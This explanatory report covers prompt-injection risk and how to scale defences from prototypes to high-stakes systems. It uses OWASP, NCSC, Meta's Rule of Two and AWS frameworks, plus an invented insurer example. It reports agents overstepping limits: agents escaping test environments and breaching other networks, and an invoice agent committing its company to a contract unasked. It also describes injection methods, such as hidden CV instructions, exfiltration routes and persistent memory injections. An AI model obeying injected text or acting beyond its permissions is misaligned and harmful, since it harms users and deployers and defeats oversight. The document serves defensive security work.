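# Matching prompt-injection defences to deployment risk: prototypes, production systems and high-stakes decisions reviewed by people

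## Prompt injection and why no defence is complete

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another. The attacker puts text into the model's input that makes the model do something its deployer did not intend. The name dates from 2022, and so does the first academic treatment, by Perez and Ribeiro, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, attackers have since used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions behind Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

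No known defence stops every prompt-injection attack. Anyone who deploys a language model therefore has to decide how much protection the application needs, which depends partly on why defences fail.

### How instructions and untrusted content share one prompt

Programs that use a language model usually build its input by joining texts together. Suppose a company uses a model to sort job applications. A developer writes a fixed instruction telling the model to score how well a CV meets the job's requirements. For each application, the program adds the text of the CV to that instruction and sends both to the model as a single prompt. It then records the model's score as if the model could only have followed the developer's instruction.

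The example comes from David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published his post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his version, a candidate hides a line in the CV that asks the system to approve the application for interview. A recruiter who opens the file may never notice the line. The model receives it in the same prompt and form as the developer's instruction, and may act on it. When the post came out, The Record described this trick as possible "at least in theory", unlike the Bing and Copilot cases, which had happened.

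The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides text in content that the application will pass to the model, such as an email, a web page or a CV, and needs no access to the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. *Input threats*, a chapter of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) online security guide, the AI Exchange, notes that the person who writes the prompt in a direct attack also receives the answer, so the attack normally affects no other users unless several share a context. It can still harm the deployer by leaking secrets or causing embarrassment, as happened to the delivery company DPD in 2024 when its chatbot used offensive language. An indirect attack affects people who did nothing unusual, such as users who asked for a summary of their inbox when one of the emails came from an attacker.

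Untrusted content is any text, image or tool result that someone outside the deployer's control could have written or altered. An attacker can place instructions in the pixels of a screenshot, in a document's metadata, or in a shared database, where they remain until a later session retrieves them. The danger grows when the model is part of an agent, a system in which it chooses and carries out actions through tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. OWASP observes that with agents, the main worry often shifts from offensive text to hijacked actions.

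An injection does not have to contain an instruction; it can simply be a false statement. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that most current defences look for instructions, so they have little to detect in a planted false statement. The detector DataSentinel, for example, plants a test instruction and flags an input only if the input overrides it, which a false statement alone does not do. It is unclear how much this gap matters. The same paper cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that auditors had already checked a piece of code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

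### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

David C bases his case on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a web application inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into the text of a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it, and may be able to read or change everything in the database. Developers solved this with parameterised queries. The program first gives the database a query with blanks in it, which sets the structure of the command. It then fills the blanks with the visitor's text, which can no longer become a command.

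The fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that a parser uses to tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar. A language model, as David C puts it, only predicts the "next token", computing a likely continuation from all the text so far. It has nothing like the database's division between commands and values. Developers try to supply that division by running detectors over the input, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking for the model which part of the prompt is data. In David C's view, all these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it, so he thinks prompt injection may never get the complete fix that SQL injection got. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having but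 do not create a hard security boundary.

David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a patch. But the software developer Simon Willison drew the parallel when he named the attack, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and the buffer overflow, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since that paper also finds that the SQL remedy fails here. It concludes that any separation between control and data has to come from outside the model, which is close to David C's conclusion.

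### Attempts at a proof

Two preprints from 2026 try to turn the argument into mathematics. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, begin with the embedding, the step that converts each token into a list of numbers. A given token gets the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, and no tag records the source. Could the model, or a detector inside it, work out the source afterwards? If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any such test can reach is

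P = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are in the model's internal representations. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Even at a TV of 0.98, which would be very good separation, the best possible test mislabels one representation in a hundred, and an attacker who can try many wordings will search for ones that get mislabelled.

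One step in the argument is weakly supported. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, because instructions and CVs both contain words like "you" and "should". For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in the context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and cite the success of known attacks as support. Their point about training looks better supported. Training covers finitely many examples, but the same content can be encoded in endlessly many ways, so training cannot certify that a model will treat them all alike. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not predict how often attacks succeed, and Pant and colleagues do not claim that all defences are equally weak.

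*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a theorem about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper turns similar prompts into similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. This is because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to that border, and a wrapper without sudden jumps cannot leave them all unchanged while changing the border prompt beside them. The theorem does not apply to a system whose classifier rejects suspicious prompts, because such a system also rejects some harmless requests.

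For a system designer, the list of exceptions may be the more useful part of Pant and colleagues' paper. The theorem does not apply where an external policy engine, which is software outside the model, allows or blocks each tool call. An injected model can still issue a call for a forbidden payment, but the engine can block it. This exception is less help to the recruiter, because the harm from the CV screener is the corrupted score itself, and the screener takes no action that an engine could block.

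### The confusable deputy, and what the NCSC concludes

David C proposes comparing prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem instead of SQL injection. In a confused deputy attack, an attacker with few privileges gets a component with many privileges to act on the attacker's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, describes how this could happen in a purchasing department. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests through it. The agent then alters contracts and approves payments that are beyond an ordinary user's permissions. These actions look legitimate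 in the audit log because a trusted agent performed them, so nobody notices for some time.

Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no available change to the model removes the confusion. He concludes that developers should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of a successful injection, and treat the risk that remains with all controls in place as residual risk. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he says, it may not be a suitable use for a language model. He also warns buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

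One design rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A company would not let a random correspondent send mail from its accounts, so a model reading that correspondent's email should not be able to either. The rule is attractively simple, but The Record reports an acknowledgement in the same exchange that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

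This argument rests on how the models work, so David C hedges it, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A new architecture could change that, but he argues against waiting because of what happened with SQL injection. It was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most of them had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers put language models into most applications without planning for injection.

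The NCSC's later advice takes the same position and adds detail for agents. The joint guidance, from May 2026, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC urged organisations to run agents in sandboxes (closed environments with no route to live systems), to limit and monitor what agents can reach, and to keep the ability to shut them down. According to the NCSC's agent guidance, quoted by Elizabeth Greenberg on the news site Digit, an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". These warnings cover agents that misbehave for any reason, including prompt injection.

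### Two kinds of control, seven layers

Reducing the likelihood of a successful injection and limiting its impact require different controls, and it is easy to choose one kind when you need the other. If a filter catches nine injections in ten, the tenth can still use every tool the system has. A permission rule that forbids sending email doesn't detect injections, but it prevents any injection from sending email. This rule is a deterministic control, which ordinary software enforces outside the model and the model's output cannot override. David C wants design effort to go mainly into such controls. Many of them apply least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

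OWASP arranges the available controls in seven layers and holds that none is sufficient alone:

1. Model alignment: developers train and instruct the model to resist manipulation, although models remain easy to mislead.
2. Input and output handling: software cleans, filters and scans what enters and leaves the model, missing some attacks and flagging some harmless text.
3. Human oversight: a person approves selected critical actions, which works only while the requests are few enough to hold that person's attention.
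4. Automated oversight: software watches for behaviour that does not fit the task, such as an email summariser trying to send a thousand emails, and can react only once the behaviour appears.
5. User-based least privilege: the agent gets the rights of the user it serves, which are often far more than it needs.
6. Intent-based least privilege: the agent gets only the rights its task calls for, so a summariser can read mail but not send it, provided the designers know the task in advance.
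7. Just-in-time authorisation: each agent gets only the rights its current step requires, and software can tighten them the moment untrusted content enters.

The first two layers make an injection less likely to work, but testing such defences on a fixed list of attacks doesn't guarantee that they will stop an attacker who adapts. OWASP groups the other five as control of the blast radius, which is the harm still possible after an injection has succeeded and the enforced controls have been applied. These five differ considerably in strength. The third depends on a person who may be tired, and the fourth depends on someone correctly guessing what suspicious behaviour looks like, whereas software can enforce the last three as fixed rules. OWASP names no flaw for the seventh layer, though someone still has to write and maintain the rules that define what each step needs.

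### Three tiers, two questions

Few applications need all seven layers at full strength. Deployments that need the same depth of defence form a tier, and three tiers are enough for most purposes. A prototype is a system its builders are still trying out, with no outside users and nobody relying on its output. A production system serves real users or handles live data, and its mistakes are limited or reasonably easy to undo. A high-stakes system informs a decision with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences, such as hiring, credit, medical treatment or a large payment, and a person reviews its output before the decision takes effect.

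These tiers combine two questions: how finished the system is and how much its decisions matter. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance addresses them separately. It covers the first with sandbox tests before release and a phased deployment that gradually increases access and autonomy, and the second by classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A single scale is more convenient, but it can obscure the fact that an unfinished system may already be high-stakes. When a system seems to fit two tiers, the stakes should therefore decide which applies. For example, the CV screener in its second week of development is a prototype while its builders test it on invented CVs, but it becomes high-stakes as soon as a recruiter uses its scores to reject real applicants.

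Unfinished AI systems can harm outsiders even during testing. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation escaped their testing environments several times and broke into other companies' networks, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Prompt injection was not the reported cause.

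Read strictly, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would also rule them out of the high-stakes tier. Yet under the same guidance, a person should approve any high-impact action, which makes sense only if its readers will build such systems anyway. A language model that drafts a recommendation for a person to decide on has less power than an agent that acts, and the case for using one in hiring or credit decisions depends mostly on how much that person can catch in review.

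## Judging how much harm a successful injection could do

How much protection a system needs depends mostly on what a successful injection could do. A team can estimate this before choosing any controls by listing what the system can reach and which decisions rely on it.

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant in three stages (all figures are invented). The developers first test a prototype on made-up claims. They then launch a customer-service assistant that answers 100,000 emails a year from customers, garages and anyone else involved in a claim. Finally, they build a decision assistant that reads 2,000 large claims a year and recommends whether to pay each one. An employee called a claims handler makes the decision.

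### Five questions about a deployment

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, keeps two matters apart: what can reach the agent, and what the agent's process can reach after an injection has affected it. Five questions cover both:

1. Who can write what the model reads?
2. What can the model see?
3. What can it change or send?
4. Which of those effects can people undo?
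5. What can it complete before someone, or some independent check, makes another decision?

The list of writers should include everyone who can influence a text, not just the person who submits it. For example, an honest customer may forward a repair estimate from a dishonest garage. The list of what the model can see should include passwords and access keys as well as documents, because each password or key opens another system. Lecture slides on sandboxing from UT Austin add assets that are easy to forget when the agent writes code, such as a programmer's uncommitted work and the owner's time and budget.

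*ROPE* (2026), a paper on a defence against indirect prompt injection, defines a tool as state-changing if it alters anything outside the agent's context (the text the model is working from) or sends data out of that context, and read-only otherwise. Tools that make payments, grant access, edit files or delete emails are all state-changing.

It helps to list the effects an agent can have as well as its tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An entry reading "can commit the company to a contract" would cover this effect, which "can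 make payments up to £500" would miss.

Whether people can undo an effect depends partly on whether they notice it. OpenAI therefore asks which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards, as well as which are irreversible, costly or regulated. The insurer is more likely to recover a mistaken payment if it notices the mistake the same day than if an auditor finds it a year later. But it can't take back a medical report it has sent to a stranger.

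The insurer's answers change from stage to stage:

| Question | Prototype | Customer-service assistant | Decision assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what it reads? | Only the developers | Anyone who sends an email | Claimants, garages, doctors and others who supply evidence |
| What can it see? | Made-up claims | Any open claim file | The full claim file and the claimant's payment history |
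| What can it change or send? | Nothing outside the test environment | Replies to whoever wrote in | A summary and a recommendation on the handler's screen |
| What can people undo? | Everything | Wrong answers, but not disclosures | A wrong recommendation before payment; afterwards, only some payments |
| What completes without another decision? | Test output | The reply | The recommendation, but not the payment |

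The harm assessment for the prototype holds only while its claims and the systems it can reach are all artificial. If a developer gives it the password to the live claims database to make testing easier, it can see real customers' files even before launch.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI offers three measures for quickly comparing deployments, to be used alongside ordinary threat modelling. The reachable surface covers everything open to the agent: what it can read or connect to, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius, which matches OWASP's blast radius, is the harm that remains possible despite the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before it needs another independent decision.

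Suppose the customer-service assistant's login gives it access to all 60,000 of the insurer's open claim files, but software outside the model lets it read only one file per conversation. Its reachable surface includes all 60,000 files, but its blast radius in a single conversation is one file. The maximum completed effect in that conversation is an email that sends the file's contents to the wrong person. If someone removed the one-file rule, an injection could do far more damage, even though the assistant would still connect to the same systems.

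OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad one from going out, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

The maximum completed effect depends heavily on what counts as an independent decision. The insurer's decision assistant can only make a recommendation, so by this measure it is almost harmless if the handler reads the claim documents before deciding. If the handler reads only the assistant's summary, an injection that distorts the summary distorts the decision too, and the maximum completed effect is closer to a paid claim.

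These measures can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It advises companies to reassess an agent whenever its tools, data access, autonomy or execution environment change in a way that could alter its impact.

### The lethal trifecta

Kinds of access that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

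A single tool can supply all three. In the newsletter version of the post, Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can file on a public project. It could also read private projects and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

Willison says in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that external communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. The vendors' fixes support this. His newsletter lists more than a dozen products affected between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, and he says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a team first has to find these routes. A tool that fetches web pages may look read-only, but its requests can carry data to the site's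 owner. Data can also leave when the program loads an image or a user clicks a link.

The trifecta explains data theft, but an injected agent can do other kinds of harm. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, examines OpenClaw, an agent that has all three properties and runs its model and tools together with full system privileges. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page or email could use it to steal files, install software or rewrite the agent's memory files so that the attack survives a restart. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* reports that security experts disagree on which three properties belong in the trifecta, and that some include the power to act on other company systems.

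### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions as well as theft. Meta names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session. A new session starts with a fresh context that contains nothing the model read earlier. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

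Meta explains the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could contain an instruction that makes it gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties would prevent this attack.

In configuration BC, Email-Bot keeps its access to the inbox and its ability to send email, but processes only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so email from an attacker's own account doesn't reach the model. The filter must also cover old messages in the inbox, since strangers wrote many of them. Some risk remains because an attacker may take over a friend's account.

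In configuration AC, Email-Bot can read and send anything but has no access to sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment. An injection that takes control of it can't do significant harm, but the assistant also has no real inbox to manage. AC better suits another of Meta's examples, a research assistant that visits arbitrary websites and fills in forms, using a sandboxed browser with none of the user's existing logins.

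In configuration AB, Email-Bot reads all the mail, but can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An injection can still make it write a harmful message, which waits for the check. This keeps most of what a user would want from the bot, but relies on the person paying attention. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a compliant design can fail.

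The insurer's customer-service assistant also has all three properties. Having a person approve every email would mean about 400 approvals per working day. An alternative version of AB would send replies only to the address already on the claim file. A garage that asked about a customer's car would then get no direct answer, but an injection in its email could not make the assistant send it the customer's file.

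An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet with no access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way, because any injection picked up while browsing would still be in the agent's context.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison liked the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft, but in an update to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data or sensitive systems. He added that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

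Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter for its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection as a matter of definition, but developers still have to work out which systems matter, and this can be hard to see in advance. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose project used a bot to sort GitHub issues. The attack began with an injection in an issue's title and reached Cline's production releases, the software its users install. A team could easily have assumed that a bot for sorting bug reports had no access to anything sensitive.

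Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Willison summarises, set a stricter requirement. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This protects the system's integrity as well as the confidentiality of its data. Developers don't have to count properties, but they still have to decide which actions are consequential.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, has made a broader criticism. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), he called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" for limiting the damage an attack can do, but not complete defences. He said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The magazine gives no details of this research, so it is hard to tell whether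 the attacks did the severe harm that Meta's rule is supposed to prevent.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not cover "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. For a system that advises on decisions, however, misinformation may be the most harmful outcome. The insurer's decision assistant reads untrusted documents and private files but can't pay or write to anyone, so it has only two of the properties and satisfies the rule. A dishonest claimant's injection can still change its recommendation from refusing a claim to paying it.

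The rule counts properties per session, but some injections last longer. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, separates injections that disappear when a session ends from those that enter an agent's memory and affect every later session. Others spread to more agents through messages or a shared database. If an agent saves notes while browsing the web, then reads them in a later session with access to private data, that later session contains untrusted input, even if its designers thought they had removed it.

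Useful agents may also find the rule hard to follow. McKerchar thinks some can follow it, but that the abilities people most want push agents towards having all three properties: reading the user's data, understanding outside material and taking action. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

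### Estimating the yearly loss

Counting properties helps a team find dangerous combinations, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed or what it would cost. For that, the team can multiply four estimates:

expected yearly loss = items × share malicious × success rate × harm per success

The items are the emails or claims that the system processes in a year. The success rate here is the share of malicious items that achieve the attacker's intended result. For the decision assistant, an injection therefore counts as a success only if it also gets past the handler. Harm per success is the damage that one successful attack could do, expressed in money.

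With invented figures, the insurer's calculations are:

- Customer service: 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 5% × £2,000 = £1,000 a year
- Decisions: 2,000 × 1/200 × 5% × £40,000 = £20,000 a year

In customer service, the £2,000 covers investigating the disclosure of one claim file and compensating the customer. For decisions, the £40,000 is a claim that the insurer paid but should have refused. The malicious share is 50 times higher for decisions because a dishonest claimant can gain much more from a large claim than from an email enquiry. Each assistant receives ten malicious items a year, which lead to an average of one successful injection every two years, so the two results differ only because of the harm per success.

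Counting Meta's properties would suggest the opposite ranking. The customer-service assistant has all three, but its expected loss is a twentieth of the decision assistant's. The prototype's expected loss is zero as long as only its developers write the claims and it can't reach outside content.

The estimates can also help the insurer decide where to spend money. Suppose a control costs £5,000 a year and halves the success rate. It would save £500 a year in customer service and £10,000 in decisions, so on these figures it would be worth buying only for decisions.

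### Why the formula ranks deployments better than it predicts losses

The expected loss is an average, and the loss in any one year can be very different. If the ten attacks on the decision assistant succeed or fail independently, the insurer loses nothing in about six years out of ten and at least £40,000 in the others. But they may not be independent, because an attack that works on one claim may well work on the next. In the extreme case, where all ten attacks in a year succeed or fail together, the average is still £20,000 a year, but the insurer loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and £400,000 in the remaining year.

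The inputs also change as attackers respond to what they can gain. If word spreads that an injection can get a £40,000 claim paid, more claimants will try one and the malicious share will rise, however rare injections were before. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents with such injections. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure can't be applied directly to insurance claims, but it is a good reason not to assume the malicious share is constant. There is little loss data to check an estimate against. McKerchar writes that no high-profile, enterprise-scale catastrophe has happened yet, and that the best-known attacks are mostly research demonstrations.

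The success rate is no more stable, since attackers can keep changing an attack until it works. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of them. A 5% success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks could therefore be far too low.

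Repeated attempts are also getting easier. In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) argues that AI agents let attackers try thousands of paths and abandon the failures with little effort. The title refers to the roughly 17,600 actions that agents took over four and a half days during the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Someone searching for an injection that works would have the same advantage, although the intrusion was not a test of prompt injection.

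Ranking is less sensitive to error because an error that affects both deployments equally does not change their order. If the true success rate is 90% instead of 5%, the expected loss rises to £18,000 for customer service and £360,000 for decisions. Both original predictions were far too low, but decisions still rank first. To reverse the order, the insurer would have to underestimate the loss from customer service by a factor more than 20 times as large as the factor for decisions.

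An attack that is easy to repeat could produce an error that large. Large claims are few, and a handler who sees several strange recommendations may become suspicious. But the customer-service assistant replies automatically, and its limit of one file per conversation does not limit the number of conversations. If an attacker used the same injection in 1,000 conversations before anyone noticed, and obtained a different customer's file each time, the loss would be £2 million. For each deployment, the insurer should therefore also estimate how many times an attack could succeed before someone stopped it, and multiply that by the harm per success.

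## Published schemes that assign controls by risk

After ranking its systems by expected loss, a team still has to decide which controls each one needs. Several organisations have published schemes for this, and some sort AI systems into levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones. The schemes measure risk differently, so the insurer's decision assistant, which recommends whether to pay large claims, falls in the lowest class of one scheme and the highest class of another.

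### OWASP's three levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of security requirements for AI systems, each written so that an auditor can check it. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels:

- Level 1 covers essential controls for every AI application, including internal tools and low-risk systems.
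- Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, such as customer-facing products.
- Level 3 is for systems that need protection from sophisticated attacks. OWASP lists critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries.

OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. Each organisation chooses its target level according to the system's risk. But AISVS contains no method for assessing that risk, so two companies could reasonably choose different levels for the same system.

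The insurer's prototype belongs at level 1 while it handles only made-up claims. The customer-service assistant fits level 2 because it deals with customers and reads their files. Level 3 is a sensible target for the decision assistant, which influences large payments in a regulated industry. However, a literal reading of "regulated industries" would put the customer-service assistant at level 3 too, because that criterion describes the company's sector and has little to do with what a particular system can do.

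AISVS is voluntary. OWASP suggests that buyers use its requirements when they evaluate vendors, and a contract could make them binding.

### Which requirements enter at which level

Drafts from spring 2026 show how OWASP distributed the controls against prompt injection. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* is the draft chapter on agents, and *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)* is a Japanese edition of the draft chapter on monitoring. A blog post, *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), highlights the basic input requirements.

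OWASP changed the numbering before release, so draft identifiers can help readers find a topic but are unreliable for citation. For example, 9.4.3 required logs that reveal tampering in the draft, but C9.4.3 in version 1.0 requires agents' credentials to change on a schedule. Monitoring also moved from chapter 13 to chapter 12. OWASP recommends including the version in every citation, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

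The draft requirements most relevant to prompt injection were:

| Level | Draft identifier | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1.1 | Screen inputs for prompt injection |
| 1 | 2.1.2 | Give the developer's instructions priority over other text |
| 1 | 2.4.1 | Define which input fields and formats the system accepts |
| 1 | 2.7.2 | Treat text extracted from images and audio as untrusted |
| 1 | 9.2.1 | Block privileged or irreversible actions until a person approves |
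| 1 | 9.3.1 | Run each tool in a sandbox with least privilege |
| 1 | 9.6.1 | Enforce rules on which tools the agent may call, and with what values |
| 1 | 9.7.1 | Check each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs |
| 1 | 13.1.1 | Log details of each interaction, by default without its text |
| 2 | 2.7.3 | Check images and audio for adversarial alterations |
| 2 | 9.2.2 to 9.2.5 | Show the approver the full action, and tie the approval to it |
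| 2 | 9.4.5 | Log enough to reconstruct who acted, with what permission and result |
| 2 | 9.6.4 | Never let the model make access-control decisions |
| 2 | 9.6.5 | Keep passwords and keys out of the model's context |
| 3 | 9.2.6 | Where an action can be reversed, prepare and test the reversal |
| 3 | 9.3.6 | Disable a tool automatically when it shows signs of escaping its sandbox |
| 3 | 9.7.5 | Verify prompt templates that the system loads from elsewhere |

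Level 1 already includes deterministic controls (9.6.1 and 9.7.1) as well as screening, so even a low-risk internal agent should have some enforced limits.

The draft agent chapter had 45 requirements, with 12 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 11 at level 3. Many level 2 requirements make the level 1 controls harder to get around. For example, at level 1, software holds a payment until a person approves it, but an injected agent might show the person one payment and then make another, or reuse an old approval. At level 2, the request must show the complete recipient and amount, and the approval must be cryptographically bound to those details, work only once and expire after a set time.

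The placement of 9.6.4 at level 2 is surprising, because the central lesson of prompt injection is to keep access decisions away from the model. The level 1 rules already cover an agent's tool calls, but a team working only to level 1 might still let the model decide, for instance, whether a customer has proved their identity well enough to see a file.

At least in this chapter, Level 3 adds less for a single assistant than its description suggests, because five of its 11 requirements concern groups of agents working together.

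The logging requirement in 13.1.1 leaves out the text to protect customers' privacy, so the log won't contain the injection. The log keeps a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the input. Investigators can use it to confirm what the model read, but only if they still have the original text to compare.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard describes the released version of the standard, which still covers human approval, tool isolation and authorisation while the agent runs. A separate chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, requires developers to screen tool responses for indirect injections before the model receives them. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security assessments, so his view that early adopters will gain a competitive advantage deserves some caution. OWASP (2026) also announced a separate Agent Control Standard in September.

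### The AWS matrix: four scopes

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon's cloud-computing business launched in November 2025, sorts systems by agency and autonomy. Agency is what a system is able and allowed to do, and autonomy is how much of it the system does without a person. AWS explains its four scopes with an assistant that arranges meetings:

1. No agency: a person asks for a free slot. The assistant searches calendars and suggests times, but can't book anything.
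2. Prescribed agency: the assistant recommends a time and waits for a person's approval before it sends invitations.
3. Supervised agency: a person asks for a meeting, and the assistant books it and sends the invitations without further approval.
4. Full agency: nobody asks. The assistant monitors meeting notes, finds that people agreed to meet next week, checks their calendars and sends the invitation.

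An attacker who can write in someone's calendar can do more at each scope. In Scope 1, an injection can produce a bad suggestion. In Scope 2, it can produce a bad invitation, which the person may stop. In Scope 3, the invitation goes out without that check. In Scope 4, text planted in the meeting notes can start a task that nobody requested.

For each scope, AWS considers six security dimensions: identity, memory, logging, safeguards such as sandboxes, boundaries on what the agent may do, and the coordination of tools and other agents. AWS describes how each dimension changes between lower and higher scopes, but does not list controls separately for every scope.

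Identity controls are among those that tighten as an agent's scope increases. A basic login and a read-only account are enough for an assistant that only searches calendars. Once the assistant sends invitations by itself, software has to establish whose authority it is using each time. AWS therefore wants systems at higher scopes to verify identity continuously and issue credentials only when the agent needs them, as a defence against the confused deputy problem.

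Logging also becomes more extensive at higher scopes. At lower scopes, the organisation records the steps of each task and how it enforced its policies. At higher scopes, AWS adds analysis of the agent's behaviour, tamper-evident storage and a record of why the agent chose each action. There, people also spend less time approving actions in advance and more time auditing them afterwards. The recorded reasons need careful handling because the model generates them and an injection could distort them.

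In the boundaries dimension, controls partly loosen as scope increases. AWS recommends fixed limits at lower scopes but allows "self-adjusting boundaries" at higher ones, so that agents can adapt to new problems. If untrusted content can influence the adjustment, an injection might widen the agent's permissions. AWS still requires that a Scope 4 agent never operate outside its designed purpose. To enforce that reliably, developers would need an outer limit that no adjustment can change.

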